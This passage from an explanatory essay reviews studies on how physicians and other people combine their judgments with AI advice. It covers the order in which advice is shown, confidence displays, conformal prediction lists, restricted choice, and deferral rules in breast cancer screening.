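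Others have gone further than the essay. In September, the consulting firm McKinsey asserted that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). The same week, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". But a second opinion leaves the first physician in place, so it is closer to a redesign than to automation.

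### Removing the override or removing the physician

If AI alone is more accurate at all five tasks, and physicians who correct it do more harm than good, then physicians should stop changing its answers on those tasks, but that wouldn't be a reason for them to stop seeing patients. A physician who examines the patient, explains the AI's recommendation and discusses what the patient wants, but can't change the diagnosis, doesn't affect its accuracy. To justify removing that physician as well, Emanuel and his co-authors would need evidence about cost or care, which comparisons of accuracy don't provide.

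The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, bases its reply on this difference. "Zeke may be right about the tasks," its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote of Emanuel, in a post quoted by The Medical Republic. "But medicine is not a collection of tasks." An AMA framework lists human connection and clinical judgment among physicians' lasting responsibilities. Clinical judgment is a poor choice for that list, since the AI may be better at it, but human connection is a stronger one because greater accuracy doesn't provide it. Whyte also asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people wouldn't, but they might change their minds if the model's patients survived more often.

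Wachter compares the physician to a hotel doorman. A manager who thinks a doorman only opens doors can install an automatic door, and may find out only later what else the doorman did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They prefer a comparison with driving. By their figures, people driving cars with automatic safety features cause 70% more deaths than Waymo's driverless cars would. They add that American physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year.

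Road deaths are an outcome, though, and no comparable figure exists for patients treated by AI alone. Physicians make enough wrong diagnoses to leave a lot of room for improvement, but their error count doesn't measure how many of the same patients an AI would have misdiagnosed. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often physicians get diagnoses wrong, and he called for studies to find out.

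Prasad agrees with Emanuel that AI could come to make many decisions better than most physicians, and that physicians could make its decisions worse. He accepts that patients will always need human contact, but doubts that this requires a specialist. He guesses that an oncologist might spend 5% of the week on long conversations about the end of life, and a nurse or palliative care doctor could hold many of them. He imagines the JAMA article proposing an AI together with a local nurse, chosen for kindness, who visits patients at home. This is a serious problem for the AMA's argument, because if physicians' lasting contribution is human contact, a health system could buy more of it by employing other people.

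Parsons and Rodman argue that someone must take responsibility for the risk of acting under uncertainty and answer for the result. They give physicians this role, which is harder to hand over to AI. A physician who will see the patient again, they write, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. They add that physicians only really take this responsibility if they still reason about the decision.

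That condition again conflicts with accuracy. A physician who reasons about a decision must be free to change it, and many experiments suggest that the change will often be for the worse. In the example of 100 cases, keeping a physician who is accountable in this sense means four fewer correct answers. Parsons and Rodman could reply that in some of those four cases the physician was right to depart from the textbook answer, though only a study of patients' outcomes and wishes could establish this. If the departures weren't justified, defenders of this role have to say how many additional errors they would accept to keep a physician accountable.

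Physicians may not want the responsibility on these terms either. According to Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asked Wachter whether it is fair to make a physician answer for an AI that was right the last 20 times and then goes wrong. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. The AMA wants hospitals, insurers and technology companies to be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product. Such laws would be fairer to physicians who have little choice about the tools they use, but would also reduce the personal stake that Parsons and Rodman consider essential.

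## Showing the AI's answer after the person has judged

Most of the systems described so far show the AI's answer while the person is still deciding. A commonly proposed redesign has the person record a judgment first, see the AI's answer, and then keep or revise the judgment.

Delaying the AI's answer is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people's ratings more when shown before the reviews than after.

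When a person judges first, their disagreements with the AI can also help find its errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person is right in 80, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 cases, which include 8 of the AI's 10 errors, so rechecking about a quarter of the cases could catch most of its mistakes. But the person is wrong in the other 18 disagreements. Someone who always keeps their first answer is right in 80 cases, the same as without the AI.

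The main risk of this design is that people will stick to their first answer. They find it hard to reverse a decision, reviewing a finished case takes effort, and they tend to trust their own confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants who had answered first. The more confident participants had been, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer, even after the researchers controlled for whether the AI was right. According to the research summarized in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice more heavily the further it is from their first judgment, although in one study clinicians moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first.

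### A chatbot that compares two opinions

*From Tool to Teammate* is the main medical test of whether the AI should give its answer before or after the physician does. It follows up the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians using it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same six cases and scoring grid. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to work as a diagnostic partner, without retraining it.

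The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians to one of two workflows. In the AI-first workflow, the physician pasted the case into the chatbot and saw its analysis before answering. In the AI-second workflow, the physician first filled in the grid using ordinary references, then pasted the case and those answers into the chatbot, read its response, and kept or revised each answer.

The chatbot could then combine the two opinions in a table showing whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each possible diagnosis, with a short comment on the evidence for and against it. Physicians in the AI-second group saw this table right after the AI's recommendations, while those in the AI-first group could ask for it. Both groups could also question the chatbot before submitting final answers.

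| Who answered | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 146 | 75% |
| Physicians, then AI (AI-second) | 146 | 82% |
| AI, then physicians (AI-first) | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

Both workflows produced augmentation. AI alone was 12 points ahead of physicians with ordinary references. The AI-second workflow recovered 7 of those points and the AI-first workflow 10, compared with 2 of 18 in the original trial. Neither group of physicians beat the AI. The remaining gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but with only 30 answers from AI alone, the trial can't show that they had closed. (The paper's abstract gives 90% for AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

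The 3-point difference between the workflows could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the grid that would affect a patient's care. If judging first protected physicians from bad advice, the benefit was too small to show up in either comparison.

When physicians in the AI-second group revised their work, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of this improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The 75% for ordinary references comes from these same physicians' first answers, so the trial had no group that took a second look without AI. The version of the chest X-ray experiment that added AI on a second read has the same weakness.

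The AI-second group may also have received a worse second opinion. The chatbot had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Because the AI had anchored on the physician's diagnoses, its agreement was poor evidence that they were right, and the disagreements that should have prompted a second look were harder to find. A designer could prevent this by running the AI on the case before giving it the physician's answers. Until someone repeats the trial that way, it remains unclear whether the AI-second group did worse because physicians were reluctant to change their answers or because the AI agreed too readily.

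Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the original trial. But their trial also removed the under-use of AI that probably lowered physicians' scores in earlier studies. A facilitator showed participants how to paste in the whole case, and the workflow gave them an AI analysis each time. Only 8% of the physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the original trial. No group used an ordinary chatbot under the same rules, so we can't tell how much the comparison table contributed.

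### Earlier experiments on thinking before seeing advice

Two earlier experiments examined more closely how people use right and wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to improve photographed meals by picking the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choosing a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

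Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make them think before accepting advice. They either made a decision before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient in 8% of those cases without forcing and 27% with it. That is a large reduction in over-reliance, but participants with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions. Accuracy over all the questions was 57% with forcing and 56% without, far below the AI's 75%. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than having to wait.

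Participants tended to like a design less, and trust the AI less, if they did better with that design when the AI was wrong. On average, they rated the forcing designs as more complex, but the differences in overall preference and trust were small enough to be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy mentally demanding work did significantly better with forcing on the full task, including the replacement.

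*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested when to show professionals an AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

| | Accuracy | Missed findings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 94% | 18% | 6% |
| AI shown with the image | 91% | 16% | 8% |
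| AI shown after a first answer | 90% | 17% | 9% |

The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They spent about as long on each image as the other group, but often looked only briefly at the AI's output. They said it was useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were more likely to feel it slowed them down. The difference in usefulness may be due to chance because there were so few radiologists, but experts have little reason to value an AI when the design leads them to ignore it.

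The accuracy figures overstate how well both the radiologists and the AI did, because only 91 of the 1,320 findings were present. Marking every finding absent would score 93%, higher than either group of radiologists. The radiologists missed slightly fewer findings than the AI but raised more false alarms. On the rounded figures, the group who saw the AI's answer immediately did better than AI alone only if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The true answers came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists, and the researchers deliberately chose many images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

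### When judging first stops paying

In both experiments, judging first stopped people from accepting some wrong answers but also made them reject some right ones. Whether this helps depends on how many of the AI's answers are wrong.

Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, readers reject 30% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones when they see its answer immediately. When they judge first, they reject 50% and 15%. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, readers who judge first correct two more errors but also reject 4.5 more right answers, so accuracy falls by 2.5 points. If the AI is right in only 70, they correct six more errors and reject 3.5 more right answers, so accuracy rises by 2.5 points.

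| AI alone | Reader sees AI immediately | Reader judges first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 71% |
| 70% | 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% | 78% | 78% |
| 90% | 84% | 81.5% |

Let *g* be the increase in the share of wrong answers that readers correct, and *l* the increase in the share of right answers that they spoil. Judging first helps when the AI's accuracy is below

*g* / (*g* + *l*)

Here, judging first is the better way to assist readers when the AI is right less than 20 / (20 + 5), or 80%, of the time. To justify keeping the reader, it must also beat AI alone, which it does only when the AI is right less than about 77% of the time. Between 77% and 80%, AI alone is better than assisting readers either way.

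The same formula helps explain the two experiments. Buçinca and colleagues' averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points on questions the AI got right and raised it by 19 points on those it got wrong. Forcing would therefore break even when the AI is about 79% accurate. The simulated AI was 75% accurate, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

For the X-ray findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to agree most, radiologists who judged first were 4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and 2 points less accurate when it was right. These small differences are uncertain, but if they hold, judging first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 67% of the time. The AI was right on 94% of all findings.

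The example assumes that readers' rejection rates stay the same as the AI improves. People may learn to trust a better AI, which would reduce the damage from judging first. But some real readers are worse than those in the example at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw only an AI's overall recommendation, which was right 75% of the time, rejected about 44% of its wrong answers and 32% of its right ones. At those rates, they would beat the AI only if it were right less than 57% of the time.

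### Newer experiments on order

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) suggests that judging first can make physicians more discerning, not just more sceptical. It compared physicians who received AI advice after an initial diagnosis, physicians who received it along with the clinical information, and physicians with no AI. The first group made the most accurate diagnoses and the group without AI the least accurate. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, and those who judged first considered the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling good advice from bad, and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. The veterinary radiologists did the opposite, perhaps because it is easier to reconsider one diagnosis in light of an argument than to reopen 33 separate findings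 because of a percentage.

*Thinking Twice* (2026) also found that people solved brain teasers better when they had to try alone before getting help. But the participants used prewritten ChatGPT prompts, and people can often recognize the right answer to a brain teaser when they see it, which is much less true of a diagnosis.

Other experiments favour early advice, or find that the best order depends on the circumstances. In two laboratory experiments with teams, *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* found that early advice improved predictions because teams were more willing to adopt it. Early advice also made teams put less effort into understanding the problem together, which hurt their performance when the algorithm was poor. This fits the arithmetic above, in which early advice is better only when the AI is good.

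The benefit of judging first also depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants got access to a language model at different points while writing an essay. Those with enough time did best when they worked alone first, while those under time pressure did best with early or continuous access. Clinicians in a busy clinic may therefore benefit less from judging first than an experiment with generous time limits suggests.

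Judging first doesn't always protect people from bad advice either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave an answer before seeing the AI's. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students.

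### Whether any order has produced synergy

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature, on 82 hard, published cases of hormone disorders. PULSE alone named the right diagnosis first in 57.3% of them, while junior specialists working alone averaged 34.6%.

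Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases, then saw PULSE's answers and revised their own. Their final accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 56.1%, and the best of them got 46 cases right, compared with 47 for PULSE. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's answers from the start. Their accuracy ranged from 45.1% to 62.2%, and the best of them, a resident, got 51 cases right. Only the group that had not judged first included anyone who outscored PULSE, but a lead of four cases for the best of six people could easily be luck.

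The specialists who judged first also ended up agreeing with PULSE much more closely than the other group did. The opposite happened with the dog X-rays, so committing to an answer doesn't always make people stubborn. A specialist who has struggled with a rare disease may be glad to give up a weak first guess. A radiologist who has marked a finding absent has probably done so thousands of times before, and may be less willing to change the answer. But when people who judge first end up agreeing with the AI on nearly everything, they also adopt its errors and have little chance of outperforming it.

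In at least one experiment where everyone judged first, people using AI outperformed both the AI alone and themselves alone. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 73% after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right 66% of the time in four of the five groups and 55% in the other. All five groups finished above their AI, though one did so by only a point. Because everyone judged first, the order can't explain why some groups gained more than others. The researchers also varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Among the four groups whose AI was right 66% of the time, final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as this separation improved.

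On present evidence, changing the order has produced augmentation but not, by itself, synergy. When the AI is much more accurate than the people using it, asking them to judge first will often widen the gap it was meant to close. It may still be worth doing for a sample of cases, because it records the unassisted judgments a hospital needs to measure what its physicians could add to the AI.

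## Showing uncertainty or a short list instead of one answer

A person who sees a single answer from an AI has to guess whether it is wrong. Three designs try to make that easier. The system can show the AI's confidence, such as "pneumonia, 60%", or it can show a short list of answers, built to include the right one at a known rate, such as 95% of the time. People can ignore either of these, but the third design requires them to choose from the list.

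### What a confidence figure can add

Showing an AI's confidence so that people can decide the uncertain cases themselves improves accuracy only if people are more accurate than the AI on those cases. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no cases, with 95% confidence on 80 of them and 70% on the other 20. If its confidence is calibrated, it gets 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 right, for a total of 90. A reader could accept the 80 confident answers and decide the other 20 alone. If the reader gets 17 of those 20 right, the team scores 93. If the reader gets only 12 right, the team scores 88, even though the reader used the display as intended.

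In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people can respond sensibly to a confidence figure and still not decide better. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. The workers gave their own answer and then chose between it and the AI's. Some of them also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people. The AI was right 75% of the time and the workers 65%. (The AI's usual accuracy was 84%, but the researchers included more hard cases than usual.)

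Workers who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. But showing the confidence made no significant difference to final accuracy, apparently because the same cases were hard for both the workers and the AI. At every confidence level, including the lowest, the workers were less accurate on average than the AI. When its confidence was high, they rarely disagreed with it, so trusting it more changed little. With only nine people in each of the eight conditions, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

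Zhang and colleagues also told some workers the person's marital status, which their version of the AI lacked. This made no significant difference to how often they followed the AI. Marital status was the most important of the eight facts, but leaving it out lowered the AI's accuracy by only one point, so knowing it gave the workers little advantage.

Showing the AI's confidence can also do harm. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities did worse when those probabilities were uncertain. Some researchers have tested a coarser, three-level signal with fact-checkers.

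### Why a calibrated figure may not help

An AI that reports 90% confidence on every case and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures are useless for finding its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. One measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. For language models answering realistic factual questions, published values are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. With discrimination that weak, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of its right answers.

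Chatbot users usually don't see these figures. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's answer and explanation and judge how likely the answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' judgments had an AUC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

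People noticed when an explanation opened with a phrase like "I am not sure". To simulate a system that matched such phrases to the model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the judgments people had made when the two happened to match. In this simulation, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

But people can know that an answer is probably wrong without knowing the right one. On multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They therefore got about one fewer question right per 100 than if they had always given the model's answer. The questions had four options, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. Even someone who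 knew the model was wrong and guessed among the other three options would have been right only a third of the time.

The models in that study are old, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that miscalibration still contributes to many failures of language models, including poor decisions about whether to act, check their work or ask for help.

A calibrated probability can also fail because of how it relates to the person's own confidence. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this with 703 people playing a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red, which was perfectly calibrated by design, and could change their guess.

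For one group, the researchers rigged the visible cards so that, among rounds with the same AI probability, players tended to see more red cards when red was less likely. Their confidence therefore misled them about when to trust the AI. In two groups without this conflict, players who started with the worse colour switched to the better one more often, by at least 15 percentage points. Adjusting the AI's figures to fit the players' confidence recovered only about 2 points. A figure can be accurate across all cases but wrong for those where a particular person disagrees with the AI, which is where its accuracy matters most.

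The display may also change people's confidence in themselves, which *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates. If someone feels surer just because the AI shows high confidence, their own confidence is no longer a useful clue about when to override it.

### How to build a list with a known error rate

Conformal prediction turns an AI's probabilities into a list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. It needs past cases with known answers. Suppose there are nine past patients, and the AI gave their correct diagnoses probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.

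1. Give each past case a score, equal to 1 minus the probability of the correct diagnosis. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. A high score means that the AI considered the correct diagnosis unlikely.
2. Choose how often the list should contain the right answer, say 80% of the time. With *n* past cases, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1) × 0.8, counting up from the smallest and rounding up if necessary. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
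3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

For a 90% list, the threshold is the ninth score, 0.90, so the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%.

| New patient | Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Heart failure | 80% list | 90% list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 5% | 3% | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| B | 48% | 40% | 12% | Pneumonia, bronchitis | All three |
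| C | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three | All three |

The method works because a new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions around the nine old scores: below the smallest, between any two neighbours, or above the largest. In eight of those positions, it is no higher than the eighth-smallest old score, so the correct diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the threshold comes from the AI's record on past patients. But if its confidence is only weakly related to which answers are right, the lists will often be too long to help.

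The 80% holds only if the new patients resemble the old ones, and it is an average across patients. The lists could include the right diagnosis for nearly everyone with a common disease and omit it for most people with a rare one. Nine cases are also far too few in practice, since the true rate could be well above or below 80%.

A list gives the reader less information than the probabilities behind it. Patient B's 80% list would be the same if pneumonia had a probability of 65% and bronchitis 30%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a list is therefore not fully defined, whereas a person with calibrated probabilities can weigh them against how harmful each mistake would be. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) proposes choosing the action that does least badly in the worst case the guarantee allows.

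### Whether lists help people decide

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested lists on 450 online participants and preregistered their analysis plan. Each participant did one of three tasks with either no help, the AI's three most likely answers, or a conformal list of varying length. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often. They also learned the right answer after each response.

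| Task | AI's first choice right | Right answer on conformal list | Average length of list | Gain over no help (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object seen for 0.22 seconds | 83% | 94% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Naming the emotion in a Reddit comment | 67% | 92% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence | 91% | 98% | 1.8 | 1.0 |

On all three tasks, people did better with conformal lists than with no help. They also did better than people who always saw three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, so making the list shorter when the AI was surer helped. The lists didn't consistently make people faster.

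This is augmentation, but it shows little sign of synergy. People with lists beat the AI only at naming objects, where people without help had also beaten it. On the other two tasks, the AI alone still did better. For emotions, people with conformal lists were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for the AI's first choice.

The design may have caused some of that shortfall, because the lists didn't show which answer the AI rated most likely. Participants therefore couldn't just copy the AI's top answer when a list had more than one. On tasks where the AI is better than the person, an unranked list hides that top answer, which is the most useful information the AI can provide.

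People gained most when the list contained a single answer, which amounts to showing them the AI's answer only when the AI is confident. Participants given conformal lists also chose answers outside them about as often as the lists lacked the right answer. In the emotion task, for example, each happened about 8% of the time. But this only helps if people go outside the list in the cases where the right answer is missing.

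### Making people choose from the list

Another experiment suggests that people don't go outside the list at the right times. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 online participants identify objects such as bears, boats and clocks in distorted photographs, collecting 194,407 answers. Participants alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the AI. One version of the system required them to choose from a conformal list, while the other also let them click "Other" and pick something else.

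Participants who had to stay on the list were more accurate at every setting of the list's error rate that gave competitive results. To explain this, the researchers compared two counts from the version with the "Other" button. Participants found the right answer when the list omitted it less often than they answered wrongly when the list included it. The second count includes wrong answers picked from the list itself, which a restriction wouldn't prevent, so the comparison doesn't fully explain the result. The direct test of the two versions is much stronger evidence that the restriction improves accuracy.

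When people must choose from the list, their accuracy is easy to break down:

accuracy = share of lists with the right answer × share of those lists from which people pick it

To beat an AI that is right 84.8% of the time, people choosing from lists that include the right answer 95% of the time must pick it more than about 89% of the time when it is listed. If the lists are shorter and include the right answer only 90% of the time, that figure rises to about 94%. Shorter lists make the choice easier but rule out the right answer more often, so the designer has to test different settings on people to find the best compromise. According to *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), people using systems of this kind have been more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

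*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that, for many kinds of data, no conformal method can produce the lists that would make people most accurate. A conformal method uses only the AI's probabilities and ignores which answers people tend to confuse.

Restricting people to a list also harms some who would have been right without it, because they can't give the correct answer if it isn't on the list. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep such cases below a chosen rate. It relies on an assumption about people's behaviour that they acknowledge nobody can verify. They found that reducing this harm also reduces overall accuracy.

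### Fighting a simulated wildfire

*Narrowing Action Choices* extends restricted choice from single answers to a series of decisions. In its experiment, 1,600 online participants played 16,000 rounds of a game in which a fire spreads across a map of 100 forest tiles. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, aiming to finish with as many healthy tiles as possible.

An AI trained on 150,000 simulated games gave every burning tile a value. The system then blocked tiles whose values were too far below the best one. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how large a gap was allowed. At 1, players could choose any burning tile, as if they had no help. At 0, they could almost always choose only the highest-valued tile, so the AI was in effect playing alone.

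Players did best at a setting of about 0.1, which let them choose among tiles that the AI rated nearly as good as its top choice. They scored 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone (*p* = 0.01). The score was roughly the number of tiles lost, so the supported players lost about 42 tiles for every 43 that the AI lost. Such synergy is unusual on a task where the AI is far better than unaided people.

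The lead over the AI is small, however, and may be an overestimate. The researchers tried about 40 settings and measured the advantage of the best ones on the same games they used to pick them, which favours settings that did well by chance. But several settings beat the AI, so chance is less likely to explain the whole lead.

It is also unclear how much the players' judgment contributed. Before the experiment, the researchers ran simulations in which software following simple rules replaced the player. The software also did best when the system restricted its choices fairly tightly. If a simple program could choose from the permitted tiles as well as people do, the result would support building a better AI rather than keeping the player. Straitouri and colleagues caution that they tested only one toy game.

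### Assistance or partial automation

Requiring people to choose from the AI's list partly automates the decision. In the medical example, patient A's list has one diagnosis, so a physician who must choose from it has no decision to make. Patient C's list has all three, so the physician decides with almost no help. The physician and the AI share the decision only for patient B. In the object-naming task, the average list had 1.7 of the 20 possible answers. If participants had been required to choose from those lists, the AI would have decided many of the cases alone.

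For yes-or-no decisions, which include many medical ones, a list contains either one answer, in which case the AI has decided, or both, in which case the person learns only that the AI is unsure. Restricted choice is then the same as selective automation.

When there are many possible answers, a restriction, unlike selective automation, can let people override the AI's first choice only in favour of answers that the AI rates as plausible. People don't need to know when to trust the AI, because the system prevents the overrides that are least likely to be right. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare this to aircraft systems that stop a pilot from taking certain actions but otherwise leave the pilot to fly the plane.

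That makes sense when the person and the AI have the same information, as they did with the photographs and the wildfire. But if the AI leaves tuberculosis off the list because nobody entered the patient's recent travel, a physician who asked about it would have good reason to choose a diagnosis outside the list, and a strict system wouldn't allow it. An "Other" button would solve that problem, but it lowered accuracy among people who knew nothing the AI didn't. Physicians who have examined the patient might use it better. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for experiments with doctors and other experts. To settle this question, those experiments would have to give participants relevant information that the AI lacks.

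## Dividing breast screening between radiologists and AI

Breast screening requires a yes-or-no decision about whether a woman needs more tests. Researchers have tried dividing the work between radiologists and AI in programmes covering hundreds of thousands of women.

Breast screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually every two or three years. In much of Europe two radiologists read each mammogram (double reading), while in the United States usually only one does. If either radiologist suspects cancer, a meeting of radiologists typically decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. Of every 1,000 women in a large German study, radiologists recalled 42 and found cancer in 6. Double reading therefore takes about 2,000 readings to find six cancers. Many programmes are short of radiologists.

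Screening also misses some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Finding more cancers at screening isn't always an improvement, because some of the extra ones may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. But if AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers, so counting them helps researchers judge whether AI improves screening.

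### The rule for passing on a case

Deferral means that a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Like the rule for chest X-rays, a good deferral rule compares costs. It gives each case to whichever of the two has the lower expected loss, meaning the average harm from their errors on similar cases. The system defers when

reader's expected loss + cost of the reader's time < AI's expected loss

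Suppose a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the radiologist's time costs nothing. An AI scores 10,000 mammograms, recalls the women with high scores and clears the rest.

| AI's score | Women (cancers) | AI's errors | AI's loss | Reader's errors | Reader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 (2) | 2 missed | 40 | 1 missed, 140 false alarms | 160 |
| Middle | 2,900 (28) | 28 missed | 560 | 6 missed, 200 false alarms | 320 |
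| High | 100 (30) | 70 false alarms | 70 | 5 missed, 30 false alarms | 130 |
| All | 10,000 (60) | | 670 | | 610 |

The AI alone does worse than the reader alone. But if the reader takes the middle group and the AI takes the other two, the total loss is 40 + 320 + 70 = 430, lower than for either alone. The best division also depends on how much the reading itself adds to the loss. If reading one mammogram adds more than about a twelfth as much as a false alarm, the AI should take the middle group too, even though it misses every cancer there.

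To learn such a rule, a system needs past cases with the AI's score, the reader's own answer and the truth, which for cancer usually comes from a biopsy. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) showed how to train the AI and the rule together. Their model can either give an answer or defer to the expert, and training rewards it for deferring on cases the expert got right. It can then concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard.

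Hospitals usually buy an AI that they can't retrain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built a system called CoDoC for this situation. It takes only the AI's score as input and learns the range of scores in which clinicians have done better than the AI. Because cancers are rare, many cut-offs can look equally good on a few thousand past cases. CoDoC therefore fits smooth curves to the error rates instead of using the raw counts. This helped when there were few past cases and made almost no difference when there were many.

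### Simulations on old mammograms

CoDoC's developers tested it on past cases, using the decisions radiologists had made at the time. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) did the same with mammograms from the German screening programme in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. When its confidence was high, their system cleared women as healthy or flagged them for cancer. It left the other cases to a radiologist.

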